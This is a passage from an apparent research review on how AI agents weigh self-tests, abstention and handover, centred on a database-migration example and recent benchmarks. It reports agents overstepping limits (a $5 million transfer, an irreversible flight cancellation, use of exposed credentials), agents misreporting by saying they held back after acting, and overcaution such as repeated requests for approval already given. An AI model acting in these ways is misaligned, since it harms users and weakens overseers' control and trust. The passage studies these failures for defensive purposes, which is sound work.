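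In one of their games, the probabilities for boxes A, B and C were 4%, 68% and 28%, and the discount was 0.2. Committing to B is worth 0.68. If the agent checks B first and finds it empty, C becomes 87.5% likely, so checking is worth 0.2 × (0.68 + 0.32 × 0.875) = 0.19, and the agent should commit to B without checking. With the same odds but a discount of 0.9, checking would be worth 0.86, so the agent should check first.

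Ding and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 100 three-box games. They varied whether they gave it the probabilities and whether its reasoning was on.

| Version | Games played optimally | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, no reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities and reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
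| Best possible play | 100% | 0.649 |

In the game above, the version with probabilities but no reasoning checked A, the least likely box, then B, and ended with a payoff of 0.04. The version with both probabilities and reasoning worked out the two values and committed to B.

A player that doesn't know the probabilities can match the best play only by luck, so the 23% is not evidence of bad reasoning. The rise to 94% shows that even a small model can judge whether a test is worth running when it is given the probabilities. But an agent about to migrate a database doesn't know its probability of success.

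### Testing out of habit

In a more realistic task, the agent had to load a data file and answer a question about its contents. It didn't know which character separated the columns, which quotation mark the file used or whether to skip the first row. It could check any of these, or guess and run its code to see what happened, but each check or run carried a penalty. The file's name held clues, such as "tsv", which made tabs more likely. Ding and colleagues varied the penalty for running code from half the penalty for a check to four times as much.

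One agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the discounted payoff as its reward. It always checked the format before first running code, however much each action reduced the payoff. A second agent had the same training but also saw the odds of each format, which a very small separate model had estimated from the file's name. That agent guessed the format more often when running code reduced the payoff only slightly.

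| Agent | Checks per task | Code runs per task | Correct | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Untrained, given odds | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| Trained | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Trained, given odds | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

Giving the trained agent the odds raised its payoff by only 3.5%. The payoff rose by 0.022 when running code cost half as much as a check, and by 0.012 when the two cost the same. When running code cost two or four times as much as a check, the odds made no significant difference, because checking first was a good policy even without them.

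An operator might be happy with an agent that always checks first, but seeing it check before a dangerous action is poor evidence that it weighed the danger. Here, a wrong guess reduced the payoff only slightly, because the agent could read the error and try again. If a wrong guess had destroyed the file, the same habit would have looked like good judgement. To find out whether an agent weighs the danger, one would have to vary the stakes and see whether its behaviour changed.

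Supplying odds can also hurt performance. When Ding and colleagues replaced the estimates with confidently wrong ones, the payoff fell to 0.203, well below that of the trained agent given no odds. Equal odds for every format, which carry no information, gave 0.251. An agent that plans its tests around its own inflated forecast could have the same problem as the agent given wrong odds.

In a study of questions about obscure facts, Ding and colleagues corrected the agent's forecast before it acted. The agent could answer from memory or look up a passage first for a reduced payoff. A lookup also improves the agent's chances of answering correctly, so it isn't purely a self-test. Isotonic regression cut the calibration error of the agent's stated confidence from 0.62 to 0.03. Given the corrected figure, the agent looked up passages more often when the reduction in payoff was small and less often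 when it was large, but its average payoff again rose only slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293.

### Tests worth less than their price

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave newer models a harder version of this evaluation. They wrote 324 scenarios in which an agent works with unreliable partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate, test or take over. The agents judged their partners rather than themselves, but the scenarios include every probability and price, so Chu and Huang could compute the exact value of information.

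In 74 of the scenarios, the agent could buy a test before starting work. The test was worth its price in 42 of these and not in the other 32. Six of the seven models bought tests they didn't need. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 of the 32 scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 needless tests the models bought, 61 could not have improved any later decision. In another scenario, the test had some value, but it cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Six models bought it. The models skipped worthwhile tests less often, although Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped 8 of the 42.

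Chu and Huang also picked out 15 scenarios in which the best first move had a slightly higher immediate expected cost but taught the agent something it could use later. In one, an agent had to choose between two advisers' routes. Reserving both had a slightly lower expected cost on that turn (1.84, against 1.86 for relying on one adviser) but revealed only whether at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser revealed whether that adviser was any good, which cut the expected cost over all three turns from 9.28 to 8.68.

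| Model | All three decisions optimal | Paid a little more to learn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 12 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 9 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 12 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 1 of 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 3 of 15 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was close to perfect, so a current model can test near-optimally, at least when the rules are written out. Seven of the 15 scenarios had a second version in which the agent could buy the useful evidence as a separate audit. Oddly, Claude Sonnet 5 bought the audit in all seven of these versions but took the immediate saving in all seven originals. It seems to have bought evidence when the option was labelled as a test and missed it when the evidence came from how the work was arranged. Pilots often aren't labelled as tests. An agent that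 migrates one batch of customers and checks the result before starting the next gets a pilot with little extra effort. If it starts every batch at once, it saves an hour but learns nothing until the end.

Telling the models the exact probabilities, which they could have worked out from the rules, helped less than it had in Pandora's Box. On 24 of the scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones.

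### Checks that agents skip

Agents also fail to check information they could easily look up. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tested agents as voice assistants in a simulated car, with 58 tools and 19 rules to follow. In 50 of the tasks, the driver's request was ambiguous. The agent was supposed to resolve the ambiguity by looking up information, such as the driver's saved preferences, and to ask the driver only if that failed. It failed the task if it acted on a wrong guess or asked a question it could have answered itself.

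| Model (all with reasoning) | Solved at least once in three tries | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 32% |

Kirmayr and colleagues read through GPT-5's failures on tasks where its results were poor or inconsistent. In the ambiguous tasks, about 90% of the failures were premature actions, in which the agent guessed or bothered the driver before gathering the information it needed. Reasoning reduced other kinds of error but did little to reduce premature actions. The models tested are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

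One rule required the assistant to check the weather before opening the sunroof. GPT-5 did so in some runs but not others, so it evidently could make the check. Kirmayr and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for completing requests, which discourages them from checking first. That would explain the skipped checks, but the researchers didn't test this.

The file-reading agents had a menu of checks, while the car assistants had to notice that something needed checking. But offering agents a test doesn't guarantee that they will use it. In the experiments in *Nudgeability* (2026), reasoning models had a tool that was free and always right, so using it every time could not have made their results worse. They still answered by themselves on 19% to 96% of the problems, depending mainly on the type of question. Whether models sought help was only loosely related to whether they needed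 it. In 17 of 18 experiments with open models, the models called a tool more often on problems that they would have failed alone, but the median difference was under six percentage points.

### Good questions and poor use of the answers

A game of Battleship can show both abilities at once. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025), a player, called the captain, searched for hidden ships on an 8 × 8 board. On each turn the captain could fire at a square or ask a yes-or-no question of a partner who saw the whole board. The captain had at most 40 shots and 15 questions.

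Human captains and GPT-5 asked about eight questions per game, several of them early, and saved some for later. Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o, two weaker models, asked 14 or 15, and Llama-4-Scout tended to ask them all at the start. This is a poor strategy because captains can target their questions much better after a few shots. The answers to 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's could not have given the captain any new information.

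Grand and colleagues then added software that tracked which boards were still possible. It could help in three places:

1. To choose a question, it took several suggestions from the model and kept the one whose answer would remove the most uncertainty.
2. To choose a shot, it picked the square that contained a ship in the largest share of the possible boards.
3. To choose between asking and firing, it compared the chance of a hit now with the chance expected after the answer, multiplied by 0.95 because a later hit is worth a little less. If the best square has a 40% chance now and would have 45% after a question, the comparison is 0.43 against 0.40, and the captain asks.

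Better questions alone raised the weaker models' targeting scores, which run from 0 to 1, by less than 0.03, even though useless questions almost disappeared. With all three kinds of help, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 and GPT-4o's from 0.45 to 0.78, both above the 0.72 that GPT-5 achieved alone. The weaker models had been getting useful answers and then firing at the wrong squares. GPT-5 did not improve significantly with help on questions or shots, so this weakness may be mostly limited to weaker models.

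Software could do this because the possible boards are easy to list, but nobody can list all the ways a migration might go wrong. The third rule also has the usual weakness of looking only one step ahead.

Agents also have to choose what to test. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a fixed number of noisy laboratory measurements in a simulation. Three models used most of their measurements to re-test candidates that already looked promising, partly because they ran short of new ones to try. A list of untried candidates reduced the re-testing. Another model did the reverse on one set of problems and trusted single lucky readings. An agent choosing pilots similarly has to decide whether to run one record again or try a different kind.

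### Nine contracts

The forecasting studies mostly asked agents for estimates without telling them how earlier attempts had turned out. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave them that feedback. They offered each model nine contracts, one after another, each to write a short Python program. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct program or lost $1 for an incorrect one, and saw the result before the next offer. If it declined, it did not find out whether it would have succeeded.

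For most of the models, Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 exercises that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They used all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable contracts, so each model could do exactly half of the contracts it was offered. A model would earn nothing on average if it accepted every contract or declined every one. If it knew exactly which ones it could do, it would average 50 cents per contract offered.

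The instructions included a warning that some contracts were very hard and that failing after accepting one was a sign of overconfidence, but the models responded very differently. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its choices over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far too many contracts at first, but by the fifth it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. Larger models did not always do better, as Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

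No model became accurate. After failing about half the time, all of them still forecast success rates above 50%. Lowering a forecast slowly would be reasonable for an agent with a long record of success, but these models had no such record on exercises like these. An agent that starts from the Beta(19, 1) belief described earlier and then succeeds in four of eight attempts should still expect to succeed 82% of the time.

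### Why caution paid

Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the models' choices made sense given their own forecasts. If a contract gains or loses $1, the commitment threshold is 50% for an agent that cares only about expected profit. Each model quite consistently accepted contracts with forecasts above a certain level and declined those below it, though the level could shift with its winnings so far. So the models were approximately rational, and they lost money because their forecasts were too high.

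Their thresholds were also higher than 50%, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. At the threshold $p$ an agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so if $u(w)$ is the value it places on total winnings of $w$ dollars,

$$p\,u(w+1)+(1-p)\,u(w-1)=u(w).$$

Suppose the threshold is 80% when winnings are zero. Setting $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$ gives $u(-1)=-4$, so the agent's choices treat losing a dollar as four times as bad as gaining one is good. But a model that discounts its forecasts because they tend to be too high would also take an even bet only when its stated forecast was at least 80%. The calculation uses the stated forecasts without adjustment, so it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

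A high threshold helps explain why Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much further than its average forecast. If most of a model's forecasts lie just above its threshold, lowering them all by a few points turns many acceptances into refusals, which is roughly what happened here. Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve, and the other models that learned to make money improved theirs only slightly. They all earned more by being more cautious in general, and hardly at all by getting better at recognizing which contracts they could do.

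Caution alone can't make money, however. An agent that declines half its contracts at random still earns nothing, because it gives up as many successes as failures. It also needs some ability to tell the contracts it can do from those it can't. Suppose an agent accepts 95% of the first kind and 90% of the second. It earns 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.90, or 2.5 cents per contract. If it raises its threshold until it accepts 65% and 35%, it earns 15 cents. It does so without learning anything new about any contract, because its forecasts already contained information that the lower threshold left unused.

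An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks would forgo a lot of good work if a couple of early failures made it this cautious. It might not discover its mistake, because it gets no evidence that it could have done the tasks it declines. Agents do get stuck this way. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose between a better and a worse partner 50 times in a row. They usually settled on one within a few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse one.

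### Making the result count

This matters for pilot attempts because a pilot is useful only if failing it stops the agent from committing. The migrating agent in the worked example runs three pilots at 0.1 each and commits only if it passes all of them. That plan nets 0.08. At least one of the three pilots fails 30% of the time, and committing after that loses 3.3 on average. If the agent explains away the failure and commits anyway in more than about one in thirteen of those cases, the company would be better off declining the migration without running any pilots.

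How an agent responds to a failure may depend on how it learns of it. The agents in *EmbodiedMonitor* often misread their own progress, but all eight models generally lowered their confidence when the simulator returned an explicit error. This is another reason to have a separate program check the pilot.

Software can also use a model's past results to adjust its confidence estimates. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes XConf, which records a model's past tasks, its stated confidence in each, the actual outcome and a short lesson the model wrote afterwards. When the model finishes a new task, XConf finds the 50 most similar cases in which the model was about equally confident and calculates how often it succeeded. XConf then shows the model these cases, prompts it for a new estimate, and averages that estimate with the success rate. If the model's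 initial confidence is 90%, but it succeeded in 60% of the similar cases and revises its estimate to 70%, the final estimate is 65%.

Discarding the 10% of attempts that XConf scored lowest raised the success rate of the rest by up to 8.7 percentage points on agent tasks. XConf could use hundreds or thousands of graded attempts, whereas the models in the contract experiment had to draw their own conclusions from at most eight results. But XConf scores finished work, so for an irreversible task it would have to score a rehearsal.

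The software can also act on the result itself. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an entry to the CAR-bench competition in which the language model only proposes actions. A separate program checks each proposal against the rules, sends back specific faults and checks the revised version before anything happens in the car. If such an assistant forgets to check the weather, the program keeps the sunroof closed until it does. For the migration, a program could hold the password to the live database and release it only after three pilots have passed an independent check. A failed pilot would then stop the migration even if the agent had found a reason to ignore the failure.

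## When should an agent decline or hand over a task, and does it?

An agent should abstain, either by declining the task or by handing it to someone else, if it fails its pilots or its corrected forecast is below the commitment threshold. Researchers have studied this choice since the 1950s, first for programs that could leave an item unclassified when its classification was too uncertain.

### Trading coverage for safety

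Chow (1970) derived the best possible trade-off between errors and refusals. His approach, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) sets out in general form, assigns a fixed loss to refusing. The program refuses whenever its best answer has a larger expected loss than that. For the migration, this rule gives the same 90% commitment threshold as before.

Chow's rule assumes that the program has the true probabilities, but it usually has only estimates. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites findings that the rule does badly when those estimates are far off. Under this rule, Gemini 3 Pro would have declined almost no tasks because of its 99% forecasts.

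An operator can get around this by using only the order of the forecasts. The agent attempts only the tasks it is most confident about, and the operator uses past results to set the cutoff. Coverage is the share of tasks the agent attempts, and risk is the failure rate among those. The curve relating the two comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), according to *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024).

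Suppose two agents would succeed at the same seven of ten migrations but differ in how they rank the ten by confidence. Each row of the table adds the migration that each agent is next most confident about. A success gains 1 and a failure loses 9.

| Attempted | Agent C: outcome | Risk | Total payoff | Agent D: outcome | Risk | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0% | 1 | success | 0% | 1 |
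| 2 | success | 0% | 2 | success | 0% | 2 |
| 3 | success | 0% | 3 | failure | 33% | −7 |
| 4 | success | 0% | 4 | success | 25% | −6 |
| 5 | success | 0% | 5 | success | 20% | −5 |
| 6 | success | 0% | 6 | failure | 33% | −14 |
| 7 | failure | 14% | −3 | success | 29% | −13 |
| 8 | success | 13% | −2 | success | 25% | −12 |
| 9 | failure | 22% | −11 | failure | 33% | −21 |
| 10 | failure | 30% | −20 | success | 30% | −20 |

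If the company accepts a risk of at most 10%, Agent C can attempt six migrations and gives up only one that it would have completed, while Agent D can attempt two and gives up five that it would have completed. The agents are equally good at migrations, so they differ only in discrimination, the ability to tell which migrations they will complete. Agent C's AUROC is 0.95. Agent D's is 0.57, which is typical of the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested. With an AUROC of 0.5, declining tasks wouldn't reduce the risk, because on average 30% of the remaining tasks would still fail.

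The operator can also set the coverage and accept the resulting risk. A company whose engineers can take over only two migrations in ten needs 80% coverage, which means a risk of 13% with Agent C and 25% with Agent D.

The table makes both agents look better than it should, because the cut-off was chosen after the outcomes were known. Six successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39%. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv instead use a sample of past cases to choose a cut-off that keeps the risk on new cases below a target, with a stated level of confidence. For a strict target, this takes hundreds of past cases, as certification by pilots does.

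### Why scoring rewards guessing

Most of the tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for declining, even when declining would save a company from losing its database. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why models keep guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average. Guessing is never worse than abstaining, however small the chance of being right, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure.

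Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined are scored this way, including SWE-bench, which supplies many of the coding tasks in forecasting studies. For agents, the scoring can be even less informative. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a finding that graders of web agents gave zero both to an agent that abstained and to one that leaked a user's credit card details.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target $t$ to the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, a correct answer gains 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. These scores make $t$ the commitment threshold. A 50% target carries a penalty of 1 and a 90% target a penalty of 9, the same stakes as the migration. (The paper gives 2 as the penalty for a 75% target, but the formula gives 3.)

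They want these targets in the main benchmarks, since all the other tests that reward guessing would outweigh a few specialized tests of honesty. They also want the target stated openly so that one model can adapt to every target. When the target is hidden, a cautious model can be better for some purposes and a bold one for others. A tester can check whether a model adapts by raising the target and seeing whether the model answers less often and makes fewer mistakes.

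The proposal corrects the incentive, but a model also needs to know how likely it is to be right. A model that is 99% sure of everything would answer every question at a 90% target. The models Barkan and colleagues tested stayed overconfident even when the instructions warned them about overconfidence. The three possible scores are also crude for agents, because a failed patch and a deleted database count as the same mistake and a useful question earns no credit.

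### Do models decline?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, along with ordinary ones, drawn from 20 datasets. For example, a dog's owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The models handled questions with no known answer fairly well, but often failed to abstain when a question lacked key facts or contained a false assumption. Larger models did hardly any better than small ones.

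Extra training in reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average for the two models that could be compared with their originals. With more room to reason, one of these models became more accurate but abstained no more often, and on one dataset less often. It often expressed doubt in its reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but don't report it. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing many needless refusals.

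Those models are now old, and the training may be fixable. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models get better at abstaining on underspecified tasks when they are rewarded for reasoning more efficiently.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), the most thorough test of agents, uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, such as a missing tool or two records that conflict, so that the agent should complete one and stop at the other. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right. One that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that decides at random would score at most 25% on average.

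| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two best models tied but would suit different work. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed more tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that abstained correctly more often than it acted correctly. Newer Claude and Gemini models abstained better than their predecessors, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining.

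The agents were no more careful when an action would change something, which is the most worrying result for irreversible tasks. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that involved changes and on 61.8% of those that only involved getting information. When the obstacle emerged during the work, the agent had already seen it in a tool's output in 74% of the failures to stop. Three models tried to make a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account lacked the funds.

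In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it acted and then said it had not. Several models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which left the customer without a flight. The order of steps caused this, because checking the rebooking first would have revealed the problem without changing anything.

### Seeing an obstacle and stopping

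Agents could fail to stop because they don't see the obstacle or because they see it and carry on. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen and colleagues measured these two failures separately. They used a set of command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and a set of customer service tasks for a simulated shop. From feasible tasks in each set, they made 96 blocked ones, which were impossible or contradictory, or contained a trap that appeared only during the work. The agent ran on GPT-5.5.

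To pass a blocked task, the agent had to do all of the following:

1. Identify the obstacle.
2. Avoid inventing a result.
3. Formally abandon the task.
4. Give the right reason for abandoning it.

The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked terminal tasks (84.4%) but passed only 26 (40.6%). In the 28 tasks where it identified the obstacle but failed, it did not always knowingly continue, since an agent could also fail by giving the wrong reason. But agents do sometimes knowingly continue outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorized, but the activity continued.

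They then tried to close the gap without retraining the model. They changed its harness, the software around it that supplies instructions, runs tools and decides when to stop. In each of eight rounds, GPT-5.5 proposed three new versions, and the best one so far went on to the next round. One search rewarded only correct responses to blocked tasks, and a separate search also rewarded completing feasible ones. These are the results on the tasks used for tuning:

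| Tasks | Rewarded for | Blocked tasks passed | Feasible tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Abstention only | 45.3% → 93.8% | not part of the search |
| Terminal | Both | 53.1% → 76.6% | 55.8% → 72.1% |
| Shop | Abstention only | 42.2% → 60.9% | not part of the search |
| Shop | Both | 40.6% → 51.6% | 40.6% → 62.5% |

A rise from 45.3% to 93.8% looks like a solution, but most of the gain in the shop disappeared on new tasks:

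| Harness | New blocked tasks passed | New feasible tasks completed | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 8 of 32 | 19 of 32 (59.4%) | 0 |
| Rewarded for abstention only | 8 of 32 | 9 of 32 (28.1%) | 0 |
| Rewarded for both | 10 of 32 | 19 of 32 (59.4%) | 0 |

Rewarding abstention alone left the agent no better at blocked tasks and halved its success on feasible ones. Each harness had only one attempt at each task, but chance would rarely produce a drop that large. The agent didn't lose this success by refusing feasible tasks, since it attempted all of them and failed more often. Presumably the changes that made it stop during tuning interfered with ordinary work, though the study doesn't establish how.

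Tuning for abstention alone even improved the agent's judgement of which tasks were feasible. When it was asked separately about new shop tasks, its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.86, about the same as the 0.83 of the harness tuned for both. An operator who measured only these forecasts would have thought the two tuned harnesses equally good, although one completed twice as many tasks as the other.

Traps remained the hardest, and none of the three harnesses handled any of the 11 new ones in the shop, even by a more lenient standard that ignored the agent's reason. This matters for migrations because many obstacles appear only once the agent starts reading records.

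Chen and colleagues also asked the agent to reconsider its decision, without hinting at which way to change it. In the shop, this corrected 58% of its wrong judgements about feasibility and reversed 2.5% of its right ones. It also caused new refusals on 3.5% of the feasible tasks that the agent had judged correctly. So a second look is an easy self-test that loses little work, at least in the shop. In the terminal tasks it corrected nothing, and 13% of the cases in which the agent had abstained fell short of the full standard afterwards.

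The study used GPT-5.5 as the agent, the customer and the judge in the shop, so the judge may have shared the agent's mistakes. It also did not fully test the tuned harnesses on new blocked terminal tasks, so the 93.8% may not hold on those tasks either.

In *HERA*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026) got better results on new tasks. They also tuned the harness, but kept generating new pairs of feasible and infeasible tasks aimed at the agent's latest mistakes. On tasks outside the tuning set, correct abstention rose from 61.7% to 83.3%, and completion of feasible tasks rose from 68.3% to 76.7%. Tuning against a fixed set of tasks may therefore be part of the problem, although the two studies used different tasks.

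### Why a test needs both kinds of task

The best strategy on a test is to refuse everything if every task is blocked, or to attempt everything if none is. Training has the same weakness, and *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) cites work in which rewards for abstaining led models to refuse indiscriminately. Counting needless refusals isn't enough, because in the shop results the harness tuned only for abstention had none. A test also has to record whether the agent completes the feasible tasks.

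How common blocked tasks are in real work also matters. They make up half of *AgentAbstain*, but probably a much smaller share of the tasks a company gives its agents. Suppose 50 tasks in 1,000 are blocked, and an agent declines 80% of the blocked tasks and 10% of the rest. It would decline 135 tasks, 95 of them (about 70%) needlessly.

Declining this often could still be worthwhile. If attempting a blocked task loses 9 points and attempting a feasible one gains 1, the 40 correct refusals avoid a loss of 360 points and the 95 needless ones give up a gain of 95. If attempting a blocked task loses only 1 point, the correct refusals avoid a loss of 40 while the needless ones still give up 95, so the company would do better with an agent that never declined. An agent that is too cautious when drafting reports can therefore still not be cautious enough when deleting records.

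### Pausing for a reason

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that an agent needs options besides finishing or refusing a task. They propose informed abstention, in which the agent blocks only its next step, names the condition that isn't met and takes a specific action to resolve it. For example, the agent asks for a required detail that is missing, or runs one limited check when it can't confirm the state of the system. If the problem remains, it hands the task over to a person. Each pause leaves a record, so that an operator can tell a deliberate stop from a crash.

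The test used 144 scenarios from personnel work and server management. In 120 the agent was supposed to stop, and in the other 24 the user had given explicit approval. One version of the agent had no policy on stopping, another had instructions to be careful, and a third had those instructions and a separate program, the checkpoint, that inspected each tool call before it ran.

| Model | Hazards stopped: no policy | Instructions | Checkpoint | Approved tasks done: no policy | Instructions | Checkpoint |
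|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 83% | 90% | 79% | 4% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% | 78% | 90% | 71% | 79% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 63% | 88% | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 76% | 90% | 29% | 8% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 82% | 91% | 46% | 63% | 92% |

When told to be careful, GPT-4o completed only one of 24 approved tasks, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The same instructions didn't cause this problem in GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an operator can't assume that a cautious prompt will affect a new model the same way.

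The checkpoint did best overall, but the versions also differed in their instructions. The agents with the checkpoint had an instruction to go ahead if the user had already approved, which addresses the fault that ruined the cautious version. Some of the improvement over that version may come from this instruction and not from the checkpoint. The agents with no policy had instructions to work efficiently and not delay, which would encourage any agent to continue.

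The main objection to cautious agents is that they shift work and risk onto people without removing either. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian accept that needless refusal is a failure, but think companies are more likely to build agents that refuse too rarely, because companies notice friction immediately and harm only later. That is plausible for a company as a whole, but it doesn't show that any particular handover is worthwhile.

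Handing over helps only if the person is likely to do better than the agent. Suppose an engineer would complete the migration 95% of the time, with the same gain of 1 and loss of 9, and the engineer's time is worth 0.2. Handing over is then worth $0.95-0.05\times9-0.2=0.3$, and the agent should commit only if its own chance of success is above 93%. If the engineer is rushed and would succeed only 90% of the time, handing over is worth −0.2, and leaving the old database alone is better. People may also get worse at the job. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation erodes the skill and attention people need when it fails. An engineer who sees only the migrations an agent hands over gets the hardest cases and little practice on the easy ones.

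### Ways to stop

An agent that shouldn't commit has several options, and they leave people with very different amounts of work.

| Response | When it suits | What the person has to do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | Nobody should do the task as requested | Find another plan | Nobody follows up |
| Ask a question | One fact or approval is missing | Answer it | Too many questions get careless answers |
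| Do only the reversible part | The irreversible step comes late and stands apart | Check the work and commit | Some of the "reversible" work isn't |
| Hand over with a report | Someone else is more likely to succeed | Finish the task | The report is wrong |

Asking a question often takes the least effort of these, but agents are poor at it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 coding and database tasks. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only if a question addressed one of the gaps. The table shows how often each model succeeded at least once in three tries.

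| Model | Database: told everything | Database: had to ask | Coding: told everything | Coding: had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The collapse makes the individual decisions look worse than they were, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. At that rate, an agent facing four gaps would resolve all of them only 14% of the time. Even so, no model resolved more than 37% of the gaps in the coding tasks. The GPT models rarely asked and built on wrong assumptions. Claude more often recognized that it was stuck, but then submitted its work anyway.

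Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. When Claude had to ask its database questions without first looking at the database, it found 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss many gaps, so it helps to explore first with actions that change nothing.

Training can make agents better at asking questions. Trinh and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap, subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and added a reward for the share of gaps it found. The trained model asked better questions and completed more new tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with coding. But asking can supply only a missing fact or approval, so an agent that corrupts half of the migrations it runs would still be incompetent at them after learning which column holds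 the phone numbers.

Doing only the reversible part works well for a migration. The agent can write the script, rehearse it on a copy and prepare the backup, then leave the switch to the new tables for an engineer. It has to identify which actions are reversible before it starts, which the agents that cancelled flights failed to do. It also has to tell the user where it stopped. In 17.8% of the *AgentAbstain* runs that called for abstention, the agent took no harmful action but never explained that it was holding back, so the user might have assumed that the work was done.

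When an agent hands over a task, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that it report what it attempted, which condition it couldn't meet and what the person needs to decide. If the agent ran self-tests, the report should also include their results and list what they didn't cover. The migrating agent might report that the rehearsal passed on every record, that 29 of 30 live pilots passed and the other failed on an accented surname, and that nobody has tested the migration while customers are placing orders. The engineer can then look for other accented names and test the migration under live orders, without repeating the rehearsal. The test results should come from the logs of the program that ran the tests, because agents sometimes say they held back from actions they had already taken.

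## Should the agent judge its own competence, or should its operators?

Before a migration, someone has to decide whether the evidence of the agent's competence is good enough to go ahead. The agent could decide this itself, or its operators, the people who deploy it, could decide by setting permissions in advance or approving each step at the time.

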